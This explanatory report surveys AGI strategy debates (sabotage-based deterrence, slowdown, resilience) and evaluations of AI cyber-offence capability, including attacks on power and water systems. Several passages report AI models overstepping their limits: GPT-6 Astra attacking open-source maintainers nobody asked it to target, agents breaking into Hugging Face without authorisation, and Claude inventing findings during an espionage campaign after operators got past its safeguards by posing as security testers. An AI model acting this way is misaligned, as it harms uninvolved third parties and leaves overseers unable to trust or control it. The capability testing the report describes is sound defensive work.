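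Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction but works differently. Nuclear deterrence relies on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Under MAIM, states sabotage a rival's AI project before it is finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It argues that MAIM does not need proof of who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it never learns who was responsible.

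RAND published its critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), the same month. Mazarr has since restated the main objections, beginning with the credibility of the threat. He thinks neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The two sides seem to have different operations in mind. Destroying a country's AI industry would mean war, but spoiling one training run might take only a single successful intrusion. A threat to do the latter is more believable, though carrying it out would delay a rival for less time.

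Mazarr's next objection is that there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vague. They propose fully autonomous AI research as the red line, and argue that red lines don't have to be precise. Their example is that American generals have suggested a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. This example gives their argument only limited support, because nobody knows whether the ambiguity deterred an attack or no rival wanted to make one. The proposed red line is also hard to detect from outside, because a company could go from today's heavy use of AI agents to full autonomy without building anything new that a satellite could photograph.

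The main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is poor visibility, and METR's experience supports it. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR's evaluators could give only a wide range for the speed-up. A foreign intelligence service would have much less information when deciding whether to risk a war.

Rehman and colleagues also question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state whose project is sabotaged ends up no worse off than if it had halted the project itself, and if the sabotage fails, it can still win. Continuing is therefore better than halting unless sabotage is certain to work.

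Hendrycks and Khoja respond by proposing to aim the most serious threats at fully automated research, which would encourage rivals to choose less risky methods. If the less risky path is worth U, winning outright is worth V, and sabotage succeeds with probability s, a state should take the less risky path when U is greater than (1 − s)V. With an 80% chance of successful sabotage, that path has to be worth more than a fifth of winning outright. A government that expects a modest prize from winning would easily accept this, but one that expects world domination, which is the kind MAIM most needs to deter, might not.

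The last objection is that MAIM makes war more likely. In their original critique, the RAND researchers warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for signs of a breakthrough and misreads them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that frightened states would strike early anyway, and that MAIM would at least give them agreed escalation steps, talks about red lines, and eventually inspections.

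Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and has questioned whether governments would have the foresight to act at all. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their computers. They are probably right about that, and MAIM is convincing as a prediction that states will consider sabotage. It is less convincing as a policy, because the means of sabotage already exist but the inspections and agreed red lines that would make MAIM safe do not.

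### Why sabotage can beat cooperation

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to explain how two states could end up sabotaging each other even though both would prefer to cooperate. Its first model is a prisoner's dilemma played once by the United States and China. The payoffs below are invented to show the logic. The first number in each cell is the American payoff.

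| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| United States sabotages | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 5 by sabotaging and 4 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. Sabotage is the better choice either way, and China's position is identical, so both sabotage and each gets 2, when each could have had 4 if both had cooperated. This is an equilibrium because neither can improve its result by changing course alone.

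Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because in textbook models repetition helps cooperation by letting the victim punish a cheat. If each side cooperates until the other sabotages, and then sabotages for ever, cooperation can last under the payoffs above as long as both sides value next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's, since (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 1/3. If a wonder weapon raises the lone saboteur's payoff from 5 to 10, they must value next year's payoff at least three-quarters as much. If the weapon also leaves the victim unable to retaliate, the saboteur faces no punishment, and cooperation cannot last however much both sides value future payoffs.

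The last extension adds risks that both countries share, such as misuse or an AI that escapes control. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each country 100 points, and each country that chooses sabotage raises its probability by 1.5 percentage points, perhaps because laboratories under attack neglect safety. Every saboteur then costs both countries 1.5 points:

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
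|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 4, 4 | −0.5, 3.5 |
| United States sabotages | 3.5, −0.5 | −1, −1 |

Cooperation is now better whatever the other side does. In this example, it becomes better once each saboteur adds more than one percentage point of risk.

Wonder weapons can undo this by raising the prize for a lone saboteur. If the prize is 10, the same 1.5 points of risk reduce the saboteur's payoff to 8.5, still well above the 4 it gets from cooperating. Its victim loses less by giving way (−0.5) than by fighting back (−1). The game becomes chicken, in which each side gains by convincing the other that it will not back down. Cooperation becomes the best choice again only if each saboteur adds more than six percentage points of risk.

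These numbers represent governments' beliefs, so evidence about the risk could change the game even if the technology stayed the same. Good evidence that a runaway AI would harm its owner as much as anyone else might encourage cooperation more than a promise would. But the models treat each country as one player, whereas in the United States rival companies do most of the racing. A separate RAND model, which weighs the gain from being first against the shared dangers, suggests incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

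### Slowing down and cooperating

A moratorium would stop frontier development until scientists know how to control the resulting systems. An agreed slowdown is milder and gives safety research and governments time to catch up. Both depend on every serious competitor taking part and being able to check on the others. They typically fail through cheating, which may stay hidden for months while the honest party falls behind. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop violations, and they see the threat of sabotage as a means of enforcing one. A slowdown could therefore be combined with MAIM, although a treaty backed by sabotage would carry many of the dangers Mazarr describes.

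In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the industry's pace, and then seeking cooperation between countries. Each step is harder than the one before. A company can admit evaluators on its own, and Anthropic promised to. Rivals who coordinate their pace may face obstacles under competition law, and the last step requires China's cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to match the first step. President Trump refused to slow down and, according to the Associated Press, vowed never to "stifle" AI.

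China's public position favours international cooperation on AI but not a pause. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping launched in October 2023, says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others. It reads partly as a complaint about American chip controls. Mazarr notes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think that applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. A government that thinks this way has little reason to panic about an American breakthrough or to make concessions for a slowdown.

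Cooperation on specific dangers requires less of both sides because neither has to stop developing AI. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) calls that agreement modest but says it could be a foundation for more. Neither country can deal alone with terrorists who use AGI to develop new weapons of mass destruction, or with autonomous agents that set off a crisis. This strategy assumes that both governments fear those dangers enough to cooperate on them despite their rivalry. They did announce a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. The strategy fails if the two sides keep meeting but neither changes what it builds or how it behaves in a crisis.

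The choice is also morally difficult. RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* applies the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that hold for anyone, such as preventing suffering, and reasons that come from a particular role, such as a president's duty to Americans. Nagel thought that both kinds were legitimate and that reasoning could not remove the tension between them. A leader who accepts a greater risk of global catastrophe to improve the country's chance of winning still faces that tension, even if the leader calls the choice national security.

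### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take the race to AGI as given and ask how the United States can avoid disaster along the way. They propose that it make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop counters to new AI-enabled weapons as they appear, so that adversaries have less to gain from aggression. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. In an interview with RAND (2026), they compare the transition to shooting rapids, where the crew must keep the boat upright in a strong current without being able to see past the next boulder.

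The word "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, where it meant being resilient enough that a leader did not have to respond at once to an incoming weapon. In the 1950s, many people feared that a surprise attack could disarm a superpower. By the late 1960s, both sides had forces likely to survive a first strike, which gave their leaders time to think and made crises less intense. Frelinger and Mueller want a similar change in AI competition, so that one country's breakthrough does not force another to act immediately.

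Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, is similar. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it does not fall far behind, and prepare society for attacks and accidents. Like Frelinger and Mueller, Mazarr expects a long and uneven transition with many separate dangers.

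Mazarr's advice about data centres is the opposite of Hendrycks and Khoja's. He would hide, disperse, harden and defend AI infrastructure so that no one could knock it out in a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavy hardening could look like a drastic escalation, because MAIM only works if projects stay visible and vulnerable. A government has to choose between these approaches before it decides where to build. Hidden and well-defended data centres would also be harder to switch off if the danger turned out to be an AI that no one controls, a drawback that neither side discusses at length.

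Other work treats resilience as a way to compete. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries are competing to accumulate net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country with somewhat weaker models could come out ahead if it had fewer disasters and recovered from them faster. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) goes further and would make resilience the central goal of public policy, in contrast to what it calls the existing wait-and-see approach.

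Rideout depends on having time to prepare. The change Mueller describes in the nuclear rivalry took more than a decade, and planners knew that a missile submarine at sea, for example, was a survivable force. Nobody yet knows the equivalent for an economy that runs on AI. If a superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, most of the hardening will be unfinished. Many of these measures still pass the no-regret test, because better cybersecurity and disaster recovery also help against ordinary criminals and storms. When the strategy fails, it is usually because every department relabels its existing budget as resilience and little gets stronger.

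### Keeping options open

Chessen himself proposes a strategy called Freedom of Action. Committing too early or too late shuts off other strategies, so he wants the United States to build up its geopolitical advantage while protecting humanity's survival and ability to make its own choices. A Chinese planner would notice that he is still trying to secure an American advantage.

Some options expire unless governments work to keep them open. A government that might want a verified slowdown in 2029 has to train inspectors and develop monitoring equipment now. Options can also interfere with one another. Planting the means to sabotage Chinese data centres keeps mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) available, but if China discovers them, it will have little reason to believe an American promise of restraint. Releasing an open-weight model is irreversible, because no one can recall the weights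 (the numbers that make up the model) once people have downloaded them.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) suggest that every camp should want to preserve both a society in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI and enough stability between rival powers to build that society. A government could rule out options that would destroy either.

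When this strategy fails, it is usually because nobody ever decides. Officials can guard against this by setting signposts for each strategy. The table lists some possible tests.

| Strategy | What it assumes | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | A lead lasts long enough to use | Rivals match each new model before the armed forces have adopted the last one |
| MAIM | States can see a bid for dominance in time to stop it | Intelligence agencies learn of major advances only when companies announce them |
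| Slowdown | Competitors can check each other's restraint | Trial inspections fail to find a training run that the host has hidden |
| Cooperation | Rivals fear some dangers more than they fear each other | A serious AI accident happens and neither side uses the agreed channel |
| Rideout | Change is gradual enough for defenders to adapt | One new AI capability disables several well-defended networks at once |

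The test for racing is probably the easiest to run today, because analysts can compare the release dates and scores of American and Chinese models. The test for MAIM is difficult because analysts cannot count successful concealments until later.

### What states without frontier models can choose

Most countries cannot race, and few could carry out the sabotage that MAIM requires. In RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), Matan Chorev says no emerging power has all the chips, computing power, capital, talent and energy needed to develop frontier AI. Many of these governments had hoped to become more independent as the world became less dominated by one power. Ahmed and Chorev think AI will frustrate that hope and may widen the gap. They advise countries to manage their dependence by building what they can at home and helping to shape international arrangements for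 the rest.

The simplest course is to buy access to American models, which are among the best available, but the US government or the company could withdraw that access. Open-weight Chinese models are usually weaker, but no one can take them back once a country has downloaded them. The Cipher Brief reports that they are becoming the standard base for national AI projects across much of the developing world. A health ministry could use an American model every day and keep an open-weight one on its own servers in case the service stops. The ministry would have to test the open-weight model for hidden flaws and practise switching to it.

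Some middle powers have more leverage than their AI companies alone would give them, because they control essential parts of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce many of the processors and much of the memory that frontier models run on. These countries can offer reliable supply in return for guaranteed access to models or a seat in safety talks. Countries that do not control part of the supply chain could pool money and computing power, though shared projects tend to move slowly when each government wants the data centre in its own country.

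A state of any size can also choose to prepare to withstand the transition, and for most states this is the realistic core of a strategy. The superpowers' choices still matter to them. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a nuclear power with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. A country that hosts an American company's largest data centres could become a target under MAIM without any say in what the company trains there, so it should ask for a say before it grants planning permission.

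## Assessing AI-enabled cyber threats

Whichever strategy a government chooses, criminals and foreign states will keep attacking its networks, and AI is making the attacks cheaper. To judge how bad this could get, a planner needs to know who can attack, how often they try, how often they succeed, what each attempt costs them, and what defences they had to get through. The expected number of break-ins per year is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, so AI can raise it by increasing attempts, even if each one is less likely to succeed. For example, a skilled team that breaks into four of the ten companies it targets causes fewer break-ins than an automated operation that breaks into nine of two hundred.

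Controlled tests measure the success rates and costs of attacks fairly well, but they can't show how often anyone attempts one. Planners have to estimate that from reports of real attacks, which are much less complete.

### Tests on undefended networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of the most detailed tests. Its simplest are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. But each exercise covers one skill, while a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines.

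AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack from start to finish. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would require about 20 hours from a human expert. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

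Weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Both Mythos versions had the same name, so a risk assessment that lists models by name can go out of date without anyone noticing.

A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in seven steps according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first Mythos version got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so AISI could not tell how well it would have handled the industrial equipment. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. One small range provides little evidence about whether AI could cut off a city's water.

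Neither range had anyone defending it, and both lacked security tools that many companies use. A model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms in a real network. The designers had also built in a route to the goal. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

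AISI also measures time horizons for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software, but at 80% reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The first rate implies growth of about 2.8 times a year and the second nearly six times. The second estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI did not know whether a faster trend had begun.

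Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI has the same trouble as METR in measuring the best models. Without a token cap, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon, so AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, though attackers have no reason to limit themselves in this way.

### A test on a hardened network

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from a much harder range. Zero Energy represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks, protected internal traffic and automated security software on its machines. AISI planted no route through it. The models had to gain administrative control of the research network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished, as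 Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve its hardened cyber range. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median as 15.4 hours and $168. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but that is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 80% would do the same about 7% of the time.

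Nobody was watching the network while the models attacked it. AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they did not work well with the simulation. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without login credentials. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

Some of these differences may make real networks easier to attack, since many are full of old, unmaintained systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. He thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also warned that the test gives no evidence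 that a model could evade a capable security team.

AI models seem to be improving only slowly at evading detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, a network that people monitor is a good deal safer than Zero Energy was.

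AISI had found a different problem with GPT-6 Astra in September. In a simulation, the model attacked maintainers of open-source software whom nobody had asked it to attack, as Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains. A supply-chain attack compromises a supplier to reach its customers. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker using such a model might hit organisations they never chose to target. OpenAI's agents had already broken into the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation in July.

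### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI uses thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. In its Preparedness Framework, a model is High for cyber risk if it removes a bottleneck that now limits the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it meets either of two tests:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.
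- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In August 2026 it said that Astra's early results were too strong to rule out a Critical rating, and it later decided that the model met that threshold. OODA Loop reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, which means it needs stronger safeguards during development and before release.

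Zero Energy gives the second test some outside support, because Astra was given only a goal and worked out its own methods. But Irregular found that Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning, and a network can have strong security controls and still have nobody on duty. A Critical rating is a good reason for a government to re-examine its most important networks, but it does not give the odds of an attack succeeding against any one of them.

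### What ten attempts are worth

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The first Mythos version had a 30% success rate on The Last Ones. At that rate, ten attempts would have a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, chance of at least one success.

Repeated attempts on the same network are not independent, because they meet the same defences and the model has the same weaknesses each time. Suppose a model's attempts succeed 30% of the time on average. If it can always break into 30% of networks and never into the rest, ten attempts on one network are no better than one. If instead half of all networks are immune and each attempt on the others has a 60% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts on a randomly chosen network will succeed about 50% of the time.

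Defenders also react. If half of all failed attempts lead them to notice the attacker and shut him out, his chance of ever getting in is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%.

Attempts on ten different networks are much closer to independent than ten attempts on the same one. The 97% is therefore a reasonable estimate for a gang willing to extort any hospital, but a poor one for a spy agency trying to get into a particular ministry. Even for the gang, it is too high if the hospitals all use the same well-protected supplier. The 30% is also rough, because 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is only about half.

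### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The operators got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending the work was legitimate security testing.

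Security researchers objected that Anthropic had not published the technical traces others would need to check its account. Some also doubted that the campaign was much of an advance, since the group relied mostly on common hacking tools. Anthropic said that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. The share of the work done by people is also hard to interpret. It may have been only a tenth, but it included deciding when to go further and possibly most of what made the campaign succeed.

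A year later it was much clearer that attackers were using AI agents in large numbers. On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free tool that connects to an AI model and automates most of an intrusion. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that some attacks went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI said that people with "minimal technical expertise" could run several complex operations at once. The developer had withdrawn ARTEX in October, but copies still circulate.

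iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists some of the cases. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly using ARTEX, that stole about 8.2 million records. Another attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code to expose the personal data of about 67,000 people at South Korean banks.

Planners should check whether reported figures refer to attempted attacks or confirmed breaches. The Vanguard USA says a Chinese espionage group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, while iAfrica says the group attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. It is similarly unclear whether a breach at the software supplier ConnectWise gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customer systems or only let them try to get in; at least 162 were confirmed as compromised.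 On the lower figures, about 4.5% of Vapor Panda's attacks and 7% of the ConnectWise attempts succeeded. Both rates are minimums, because investigators never find every victim. If they are roughly right, these campaigns succeeded mainly because they attacked so many targets, as most individual attacks failed.

*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), by the US cyber defence agency CISA, similarly says that tools like ARTEX exploit the same weaknesses by the same methods as before, but reach more organisations, faster. It reports "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) notes that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached. The public therefore has no count of attempts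 against American infrastructure and no success rate, the two figures a planner most needs.

### How long before open models catch up

Attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so defenders have from the release of a frontier model until the release of an open model of similar ability to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that this gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In its tests, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as models released 4 months earlier, and got as far on The Last Ones as a model released almost 7 months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a similar gap for the newer GLM-5.3.

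The table adds AISI's 4 to 7 months to the dates of three frontier models.

| Frontier model | First announced or released | Open-weight equivalent expected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August to November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January to April 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Late November 2026 | Late March to late June 2027 |

The NCSC also expects open models to reach Astra's level during 2027. A hospital group that takes three months to approve and install a security change would have one to four months to spare before open models caught up, if it started on the day of the frontier release. AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in frontier capability as quickly.

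A gap of several months between models can be a smaller safety margin than it sounds. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model 4 to 7 months behind the frontier can still handle tasks 36% to 55% as long as the frontier model can.

The gap also depends on what counts as catching up. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 could complete The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control over what the target program does, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for an average of 20. The first open model that can do something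 dangerous may therefore arrive months before one that does it reliably, and a criminal group willing to keep trying could use the earlier model.

Price also matters. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Real attackers seem to care about cost. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most popular among ARTEX users because they are cheap, are capable enough and rarely refuse requests.

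Some attackers will use commercial AI models rather than wait for open weights. Amazon found ARTEX agents stealing access keys for commercial models and using the keys to pay for more theft. Other attackers will try to trick the models into helping. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once, though OpenAI can monitor the accounts involved and close them.

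### Whether AI favours attack or defence

The best reason to expect defenders to benefit eventually is that they can look for flaws in their own software before anyone attacks it, and one fix can protect every customer. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that greater investment on both sides would favour attackers at first and defenders later.

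In a simple model, an attacker's chance of finding a usable flaw first rises and then falls as AI helps both attackers and defenders find more flaws. Suppose a program has 20 flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability x, and a defender independently finds and fixes each one in time with the same probability. The attacker can use any flaw that he finds and the defender doesn't fix in time, so each flaw is usable with probability x(1 − x). When x is 5%, the attacker has a 62% chance of having at least one usable flaw. That chance is nearly 100% when x is 50%, and 18% when x is 99%.

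That result depends on customers installing the fixes. If both sides find 99% of the flaws but a customer has installed only nine in ten of the fixes, the attacker's chance rises back to about 90%. Better AI would greatly help the software company, but it would hardly help that customer and would also help anyone attacking them.

The evidence suggests that, in the short run, AI helps attackers more than defenders. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says he thinks the main change is in who gets an attacker's close attention. Skilled hackers used to be scarce and went after valuable targets, so a small organisation with unusual software was fairly safe. AI agents are cheap enough to run that attackers can now examine everybody. Roth adds that an alert can reach a security team in seconds, but deciding to take an important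 system offline can still take an hour.

Defenders can also automate their responses, and MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes an executive at the security company Elastic who says they must. Elastic sells such tools, but it found that attackers use stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, which suggests that people alone will often be too slow. Today's AI attack tools tend to sacrifice stealth for speed, which gives defenders a chance to catch them. Defenders could lose that advantage if models get better at hiding, so planners should track models' evasion scores separately from their overall cyber scores.

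The balance will probably shift towards defence first at large software and cloud companies, which can use AI to find flaws in their own software and update their systems within hours. The shift may take far longer in places such as waterworks, where a computer can stay in service for decades and installing an update can mean shutting down the plant.

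## Protecting critical infrastructure

Waterworks and power stations that are slow to update their computers can still make themselves much harder to damage by limiting outside access to their equipment and preparing to run or rebuild without it. Most of this advice is older than AI agents, but it matters more now that attackers no longer overlook small utilities.

### One attack on power, one on water

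On 29 December 2025, during a spell of snow and frost, attackers tried to destroy equipment across Poland's energy system. CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. Grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. Even if all 30 had stopped, the national grid would have stayed stable. At a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, security software blocked an attempt to wipe the computers. Signs of an intruder there dated back months.

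The attack caused more disruption at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that the attackers shut down the plant's steam turbine and the system that treats its process water. The operators reacted quickly, so the outage was short and nobody lost heating. Investigators then spent more than three months working out how the attackers had got in.

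From 27 July 2026, water utilities in at least seven US states reported cyberattacks that left them unable to monitor their equipment and, in some cases, to control it. According to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the effects included flooding and a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. Turan's *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (2026) reports that one coordinated attack affected more than 30 systems in Minnesota alone. Officials suspected Iranian hackers but had reached no firm conclusion. Staff isolated the affected systems and prevented major risks to public health, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* (2026).

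Basic failings helped the attackers in both countries. Many of the Polish devices still had their factory passwords. The American utilities had left the controllers for their pumps and valves open to the internet. The FBI, CISA and other agencies had warned of attacks on such equipment in April, nearly four months earlier, in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), so publishing good advice was not enough.

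The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report no AI role in the water attacks. In a separate campaign, NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, warned on 19 August that attackers were using AI to write tools for use against Siemens controllers in American plants. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes that activity as mostly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction.

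### Why power and water are hard to defend

Much of the equipment was built before anyone expected outsiders to connect to it. *CI Fortify* (2025), guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), attributes this to slow replacement and long engineering contracts that did not account for cyber security. Manufacturers eventually stop issuing fixes for old controllers, though the pumps they control may work well for another twenty years.

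Many operators are also tiny. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve fewer than 3,300 people. A security specialist who costs $100,000 a year adds $1 to each customer's annual bill at a utility with 100,000 customers, and $100 at one with 1,000. Small utilities therefore buy help from contractors, who tend to install the same set-up everywhere. The FBI and EPA found that several victims had similar third-party set-ups, which may have let attackers repeat a successful attack many times. In Poland, it is common to use the same accounts and passwords at many energy sites.

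Power companies face long waits for large equipment. In 2024 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put delivery times for large transformers at 80 to 210 weeks, or about one and a half to four years. A utility may need days to recover from an attack that wipes a computer, but an attack that physically damages several transformers could leave a region short of power for much longer.

### Deciding what has to keep running

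An operator should begin by ranking its functions by how much harm losing them would cause. The pumps that supply a hospital should rank above the billing system, even if the billing system cost more. In joint guidance with American and other partners, ASD's ACSC (2026) advises operators to identify their critical customers, such as military bases and emergency services. It then advises them to set a target for what those customers need, for example in megawatts or gallons of water a day. The target is usually well below normal output, which makes the later steps cheaper.

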